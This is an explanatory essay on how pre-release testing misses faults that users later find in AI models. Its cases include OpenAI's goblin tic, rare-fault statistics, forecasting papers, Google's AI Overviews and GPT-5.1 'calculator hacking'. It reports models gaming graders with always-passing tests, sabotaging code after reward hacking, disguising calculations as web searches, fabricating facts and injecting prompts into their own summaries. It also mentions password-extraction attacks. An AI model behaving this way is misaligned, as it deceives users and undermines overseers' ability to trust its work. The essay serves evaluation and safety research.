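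A simple explanation is that training raised the score of the word "goblin" in every context. A token's probability depends exponentially on its score, so adding c to a rare token's score multiplies its probability by about exp(c). If c is 1.1, the probability roughly triples. With invented numbers, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy personality and from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere. Both shares triple, but hardly anyone would notice the second increase.

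The figures from real conversations fit this less well, since mentions rose about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Part of it may come from users who ask about goblins, for instance when planning a game. Their requests keep the default count fairly high whether or not the model habitually uses goblin metaphors, so extra metaphors raise the count by a smaller percentage.

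OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention them even without any Nerdy prompt. OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers and a reward doubles this to 0.2%. If the developer then reuses the highest-scoring answers as training examples, and answers with goblins are twice as likely to be selected, about 0.4% of the examples mention goblins. For a second model that starts at 0.4% and goes through the same process, the share is about 1.6%. If the developer selected answers at random instead, reusing them would leave the share unchanged.

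### Goblins in small open models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used the goblin case to study when a trained behavior spreads. They trained small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt before every question, and measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. The behavior spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others.

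Another training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. With this prompt, the habit hardly spread to other prompts, leaving a gap of 62 percentage points between them and the training prompt. Taken alone, this result seems to contradict OpenAI's account.

Another experiment suggests how both could be right. The researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under one of three system prompts. Under prompts not used in training, the model mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its answers after the first stage and 68.0% after the second. Models that had only the second stage did so in 0.4% of answers. Training under a system prompt strengthened the habit under other prompts too, but only if the model had already learned it without a system prompt. OpenAI's reused answers may have similarly taught its models the habit before later Nerdy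 training strengthened it.

Zhao and colleagues explain the spread by a default persona that influences a model's behavior under every prompt. A habit should spread more widely when the training prompt's persona is closer to this default. They measured closeness by comparing the models' average activations under different prompts. Across four behaviors and 15 training prompts, habits spread less widely when the training persona was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. But they taught the habits through examples, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward, and the models they tested are far smaller than GPT-5.

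### Why no evaluation flagged it

A single goblin metaphor is acceptable, and OpenAI admitted that one could even be charming. The only problem was how often the models used them, which an evaluation can miss because it usually scores one answer at a time. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, so identifying one requires repeated observations.

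Even a developer who counted the word "goblin" might have missed the increase in a small test. If one answer in 5,000 had mentioned goblins before GPT-5.1, a 175% increase would have raised this to about one in 1,800. The most likely count in 1,000 test answers would have been zero both before and after the increase.

A test can also miss a habit when its questions are too direct. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reported several experiments with GPT-5 models. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the results were evidence against reward training as the cause, but OpenAI then reported that reward training was the cause. These questions were about creatures, while the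 habit was to bring creatures into answers about something else, such as a software bug.

Counting words in production traffic avoids both problems, but the developer needs to know which words to count. To find them, it could compare every word's frequency between two releases and look at the largest changes. Among tens of thousands of words, some will rise by chance, so Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidates in one sample and testing them in another. They also recommend having people judge whether each use was appropriate. OpenAI's search shows why this is necessary. It identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

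### The repair and the line in Codex

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, whose prompt had brought out the most goblins, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did because of what it had learned in training.

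This time, OpenAI employees noticed the goblins before the release, as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

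Users found the instruction because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version on GitHub. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the published files include what appears to be the whole system prompt for GPT-5.5. An X user called arb8020 posted about the instruction shortly after the model's release in late April. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible and guessed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

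Outside evidence soon supported his claim. The model-comparison site LMArena reported that GPT-5.5 used more creature words on the site, where no instruction suppressed them, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about 'goblins'*. Some people who used the model through OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a computer, had also noticed it mentioning goblins more often. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed on X that the habit was one reason for the Codex instruction. Wired reported on the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

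Staff therefore deserve most of the credit for finding the cause, and users for making OpenAI explain it. OpenAI might have published the explanation anyway, but the timing suggests that the attention led it to publish sooner.

PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" that did not address the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, which still used goblin metaphors when the instruction was absent. OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who liked the goblins. But the criticism is less fair to the repair as a whole, because OpenAI had also changed the reward and the training data for future models. It is harder to establish whether those changes worked, since Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the models released by October 2026.

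### Side effects without a telltale word

The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this side effect only because it was a single noun, which anyone can search for. A reward might also change how often a model uses its tools, how confident it sounds or how it interprets an ambiguous request. Such changes could spread in the same way and go unnoticed for much longer. This concern is reasonable, but the goblin case cannot show how common such changes are, because it is a single example that people found because it was conspicuous.

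Experiments with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task, provide better evidence that harmful habits can spread too. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted a test function the model had written. The model learned to supply a function that always passed. It did this alongside a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking. An instruction like the one in Codex may therefore fail to stop a more serious habit.

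The researchers then added a penalty, applied under the default prompt, for departing from the original model's answers. Reinforcement learning often includes a similar penalty under the training prompt. With the added penalty, reward hacking fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. Because the method preserves the original model's default behavior, it would not have removed goblin metaphors learned in earlier training.

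Anthropic found a more worrying kind of spread in a model that had learned reward hacking. The model also cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still behaved badly in tasks where it acted on its own, so a developer who relied on the chat tests would have missed the problem.

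OpenAI has since started to disclose some faults before it understands them. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September the company published six cases of misbehavior from the previous six months and a framework for releasing such reports sooner. In one, an unreleased model summarized its progress during long tasks so it could continue later, and 27 times during training the summaries contained what amounted to prompt injections against the model itself. By comparison, OpenAI first counted goblin mentions in November 2025 and explained them to the public more than five months later.

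## Why limited tests miss what millions of users find

Developers can miss a behavior before release because they run too few tests, use prompts unlike the ones people really type, have no measure for the behavior, or see a sign of trouble but give other evidence more weight. Glitch tokens went unnoticed for years because ordinary test prompts almost never contained them. ChatGPT's reinforcement of delusions developed over hundreds of messages, which tests of single answers don't reproduce. Goblin metaphors spread because no evaluation counted them and each one was harmless on its own. Some expert testers felt the April 2025 GPT-4o update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in its trial had liked it.

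Running more tests can help when developers missed a fault because they ran too few. But even a thousand times as many tests won't reveal a fault if the prompts never resemble the situation that causes it, or if nobody checks the answers for it.

### How many tests a rare fault requires

Suppose that every conversation has the same small probability p of showing a certain fault, whatever happens in the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

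1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the results when p is one in a million.

| Conversations | Expected number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a fault appears in about one in a million conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of finding it, while ten million conversations almost certainly contain it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If each had held only one conversation a week, the service would have reached ten million conversations in about two hours.

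A model that receives a million requests a day and answers one in a million harmfully produces one harmful answer a day on average, but more than a third of days would pass without any. A first day without harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a footnote and treats the expected number of harmful answers as equal to the chance of at least one, but the two are nearly equal only while both are small.

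The same formula answers a question developers face more often, which is how common a fault could still be after m tests have found nothing. To be 95% confident, one looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

If a behavior never appears in m tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/m, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 30 patients and no side effects, the exact limit is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%. The difference is negligible for larger samples.

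Even if a fault never appears in 10,000 tests, it could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 conversations. At that rate, it would occur about 3,000 times in ten million conversations. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but the tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester would recognize the fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check, before accepting a report of no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Chatbot tests need the same scrutiny. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 10,000 different questions, and a test that scored answers only for illegal content would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

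The number of failures a developer should expect also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of requests, under three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds answers to requests the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in the number of failures they would produce in use.

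### One answer per prompt

Many evaluations try each prompt once, so they can miss a failure even when they include the prompt that sometimes causes it.

Angell and colleagues measured this by giving 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

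Repeated sampling also revealed differences between models that had looked equally safe. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% as Llama on single answers but reached only 63.9% after 10,000 answers.

Small changes of wording mattered just as much. Another model paraphrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the original wording got a harmful answer from Qwen about once in 5,000 attempts, while the most effective paraphrase did so in 45% of attempts. These were hostile requests, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users. But millions of people also phrase an ordinary question in far more ways than a test set can include.

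Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They shifted the model's activations to create an altered version that misbehaves often. They then sampled from this version and gave each answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, would write x. As an invented example, suppose 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those 250. Each then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers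 had been sampled from the original model instead, probably none would have been harmful.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions, which makes it relevant to the faults users find. So far it covers only single exchanges. It also requires a grader that recognizes the behavior and access to the model's internals, which the developer has.

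### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behavior when the model answers it once. A prompt that has produced one good answer might still have a probability of zero or of one in a hundred of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this hidden difference between prompts to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

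The paper defines Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(100) is roughly the tenth-highest value and Q(1,000) is roughly the highest. If the public will send 100,000 prompts, the developer wants to know Q(100,000), which the test is too small to measure directly.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

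ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the tiny probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line when one plots them against the logarithm of how rare they are:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

In this equation, ψ is the score that corresponds to Q(n). The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

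Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. As n grew tenfold, the size of the exponent shrank from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in n shrinks it by the same factor, to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for Q(100,000) is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. The riskiest prompt in the 1,000-prompt test failed once in 10,000 attempts, but the developer should expect 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about once in 60.

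For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used token probabilities to calculate, without sampling, how likely four versions of Claude were to answer each request with a particular harmful sentence. They then divided the requests into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for public use, so they could compare each forecast from a small set with the true result in a larger one.

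When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of sizes, that share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250).

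For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. A developer who relied on the straight-line forecasts would have underestimated the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The straight line tends to overestimate risk. The highest of n values exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low more often than the line was.

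Another experiment came closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When no system prompt in the test had made that choice more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. The advantage was smaller where a developer would most need a forecast. A model may also act differently in a real task than it does on a multiple-choice question.

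Many small risks can add up even when no single prompt looks alarming. If prompt i has elicitation probability p_i and the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every conversation carries the same risk. Jones and colleagues found that the total could be high even when every individual probability was low. A developer who looks only for a single terrible prompt would miss this kind of risk.

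### When the test prompts come from somewhere else

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the public's prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing their test prompts and simulated public prompts from the same pool. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and their simulated public use was at most 1,000 times as large as the test.

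Developers can rarely meet this condition before a launch. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta test, and a developer can also run real past conversations through the new model. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a new model and that people may use a better one for new purposes. For example, past conversations with a chatbot that could not search the web would not have included O'Brien's questions about Bing's press coverage.

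Beta testers may also differ from the public. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes volunteer bias in drug studies, where people are more likely to enroll if they care more about their health or if other treatments haven't worked for them. Volunteers for a chatbot trial are probably more curious about technology than most people and better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. A trial with such people could easily miss how someone like Allan Brooks would respond to weeks of praise.

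A forecast can fail even when the test prompts and the prompts in public use come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a model that complies with a request it should refuse for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in public use would contain about a hundred. If these rare prompts differ in kind from the rest, the scores of the common prompts cannot be used to predict them, and a straight line fitted to those scores gives a forecast that is too low.

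The two researchers demonstrated the problem on a small scale with a model instructed to keep a password secret. A computer had optimized about 0.32% of the prompts to extract the password, and these were especially effective. A random test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, so a forecast based on such a set usually had no information about the prompts that would cause the worst leak. A set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

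They designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of messages from real users, and measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' method more often overestimated the risk on the kind of data they tested, but these results weaken the case for relying on it elsewhere.

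Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model otherwise. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The training also needs a large supply of relevant prompts, so it would not help with situations nobody has thought of.

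*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the rate varies substantially with the choice of prompts as well as with the model. A reported fault rate of one in a million answers therefore means little unless the developer also describes the prompts. The test date matters too, because *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that nominally the same model behaved differently when researchers tested it at different times.

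### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine writes above its results. Google released them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another gave a serious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

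Google had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of real search traffic, according to *AI Overviews*, the company's post about the episode. Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users* dates the first public launch of the summaries to May 2023, a year before the broad release.

Google attributed the answer about rocks to a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, but a satirical article did, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its website. The system found this page and summarized it accurately. The advice about glue came from sarcastic posts on discussion forums, which often also contain useful first-hand information.

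Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google about eating rocks. A sample of typical queries leaves out such questions by design, and a trial on real traffic would have been unlikely to include one. Google's explanation therefore fits two of the four reasons, too few samples and prompts unlike later use. The feature's fame after launch also changed the queries, because people began inventing nonsensical searches to provoke mistakes.

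The choice of measure may also have been part of the problem. Google had built AI Overviews to show only information that top search results supported, and the answer about rocks met that standard. It would have passed a test of whether a summary matched its source. Only a check on whether the source was serious or the advice made sense would have caught the mistake.

Google wrote that it had found a content policy violation on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that produced an overview. The figure covers content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. An overview can be wrong without breaking those rules, so the figure is not an error rate. Google did not say whether the pizza answer counted as a violation. The figure also includes only violations Google found, and it counts each distinct query once, however many people saw the result.

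Google said that AI Overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. On overall accuracy, it said only that they were on par with featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page above the results. Both claims could be true and the launch could still go badly. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test 21 million distinct queries without a violation to show before release that violations were rarer than one in 7 million. Google processes billions of queries a day, so even that rate would leave some violations for users to find.

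The company also warned that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Users find real faults, but a developer has to reproduce a fault before relying on a screenshot of it.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-written content, and added restrictions on when an overview appears, particularly for health queries. These changes address whole types of query, which is more useful than correcting only the answer about rocks.

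The share of Google queries with an AI Overview fell from 11% to 7% during June 2024, according to BrightEdge measurements reported in TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* The article suggests that Google wanted to show overviews only where a bad answer was less likely. But the decline had begun in April, before the broad release, so the embarrassment in May cannot explain all of it. The feature still grew, reaching more than 2 billion monthly users by July 2025, Digiday reports.

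### What varied users notice

Millions of users find faults that limited tests miss because of their variety as well as their number. They bring different situations to a model and differ in what they recognize as wrong. If a tester never creates the situation that triggers a fault, more prompts from that tester will not reveal it.

Before chatbots became popular, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) described how people notice, investigate and try to understand a system's harmful behavior while using it in daily life. In these everyday audits, users decide what to test, often together, and need no technical knowledge of the system, whereas in an ordinary audit experts decide what to test, even if they hire a crowd to carry out the tests.

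One example is a tool that wrote captions for images. Its developers had spent many months looking for gender and racial bias, but they learned from users after the release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A person who worships in a mosque sees this mistake at once, but a larger test set would have helped only if it had contained such buildings and the graders had known or cared about the difference.

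Shen and colleagues give several reasons why formal audits miss such behavior. Auditors may lack the cultural background to know where to look. Some faults appear only in social situations that are hard to simulate. Others arise because people use a system in ways its makers did not expect, or because customs change after launch. Hired crowdworkers don't fully solve the problem, since they may not resemble the product's users and they do assigned tasks outside their normal lives.

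Users can build on one another's findings, as they did with Twitter's image cropping. In 2020, a researcher named Madland posted a picture showing that the video service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face and erased him from the call. Twitter automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland, who is white. Other users then posted their own test images, with evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the cropping service for bias before using it.

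Shen and colleagues derive four phases of an audit from cases like this. Someone notices a problem, others become aware of it, people form and test explanations, and ideally the company fixes the problem. Many audits stop before the last phase. Grok 4 also fits this pattern, since one user's recording led others to vary the question and discover when the model searched for Musk's views.

Shen and colleagues chose well-known cases, so their study shows that users can find problems that experts miss, but not how often they do. Everyday auditing works best when people can see each other's results. Twitter users could compare cropped photographs, but Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was private. Having many users therefore does little to protect against a fault that each person sees alone and that some people like.

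Developers have tried to draw on this knowledge before release. For *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners who already involved outsiders in testing generative AI. Five said that users' varied experiences could cover their teams' blind spots, but that their teams struggled to use those experiences.

The researchers also watched 11 people look for harmful stereotypes in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. One participant had more to say about pictures of places where they had lived, and another found it easier to spot bias in images of familiar jobs. Yet most participants did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. Inviting a varied group is therefore not enough, because testers may set aside the experience that makes them useful. In daily use, people don't need the reminder because their prompts come from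 their own plans and worries.

AI assistance can widen the search for failures, but it may also narrow it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to find failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested scenarios, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a broader range of attacks.

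But the agents' suggestions also influenced what participants tried next, sometimes steering them away from their own ideas. Fully automated attackers have a related weakness, since they may share the blind spots of the models they test. Participants also often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. When they did, the agents largely decided what counted as a failure, a judgment the researchers had meant to leave to people.

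## Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 and the replay of real conversations

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". It found the fault by analyzing usage data, whereas users had noticed Bing's insults and GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI has since tested a method that uses an unreleased model to replay real conversations. Calculator hacking is the main evidence that this method can find new faults, and it is also the method's largest forecasting error.

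### A sum presented as a search

Suppose a user asks what 18% of 2,350 is. A browser tool normally sends a query to the web and returns pages that the model can cite. In calculator hacking, the model uses the tool to calculate the answer, 423, and presents it as if it had looked something up. This misrepresents where the number came from, even if the number is correct. A reader who believes the model searched the web may trust the answer too much.

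OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking, which implies that training rewarded it. If training rewarded web searches, for example, the model would also get credit for a search that looked nothing up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so it may also have let the model avoid the citations that a real search would require.

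OpenAI first described calculator hacking in December 2025, in an alignment blog post about evaluations based on production traffic. That month, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, estimated how common deception had been during the A/B test before that launch. OpenAI ran automated monitors on large samples of answers and on the model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering. The monitors flagged GPT-5.1 Thinking as deceptive 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 1.6% of the time.

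Those figures also cover invented facts, false claims about tools and promises of background work that the model was not doing. The card does not mention calculator hacking by name, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the models it covers. Calculator hacking therefore probably accounted for a good part of the 7.7%.

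Users were unlikely to notice calculator hacking. Someone who asks for a percentage and gets the right one has no reason to check what the browser did, and OpenAI does not publish the raw chain of thought. More users would not have made discovery much more likely, but a monitor could compare the model's actions with its answer.

### How a deployment simulation works

A deployment simulation replays past conversations with a model that the public cannot use yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

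1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model answers that message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the developer's list.
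4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions by which another model will grade each one, and measures how often each appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Developers don't have to invent prompts, so they can cover more situations by replaying more conversations. The prompts also closely resemble what the public will send, which was only an assumption in earlier methods of forecasting rare failures.

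OpenAI first tried this at a model launch with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. It estimated in the system card that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the rate in real use to be lower because other safeguards also filter the answers. Williams and colleagues later measured a higher rate of 63 per 100,000, although the two figures may not be fully comparable.

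A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested the method on 20 behaviors, from harassment to lying about tools. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

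However, the team scored a later set of forecasts than the one it had made for the launch. It registered the first set on 6 March, improved the simulation, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than six weeks after the release. It had not yet seen the outcomes, so it could not have adjusted the April forecasts to fit them, but they came too late to influence the launch. With the March set, the simulation did not do significantly better than either of the simpler methods the team compared it with.

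OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were more than ten times as large.

The method was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test uses difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and covers nine kinds of prohibited content. Over the three launches, the rate for one of these nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the existing test did so in 7 (54%).

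Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. It is still fair to count those three misses, because a test that every model passes is a poor guide to change.

The table shows 8 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the best and the worst. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

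| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
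| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

Overall, the simulation did no better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average. To score a forecast, the researchers used a penalty that is lower when the forecast makes the observed result less surprising:

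penalty = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast and q is the share of real answers that showed the behavior. For calculator hacking, q is 0.000352. The forecast of 0.000017 gives a penalty of about 0.0039, while using GPT-5.2's rate of 0.00011 as p gives about 0.0033.

That difference of 0.0006 is large compared with what very rare behaviors can contribute. The simulation gained about 0.0010 on lying about tools, lost 0.0010 on fabricated facts and lost 0.0006 on calculator hacking. The other 17 behaviors together made almost no difference, so the overall result depends on three forecasts and provides little evidence about the other 17.

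Williams and colleagues emphasize behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the new rates better than assuming no change did for 8 of those 11 behaviors, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a launch decision, but developers don't know in advance which behaviors will change that much, so they can't use the forecasts only where they work best.

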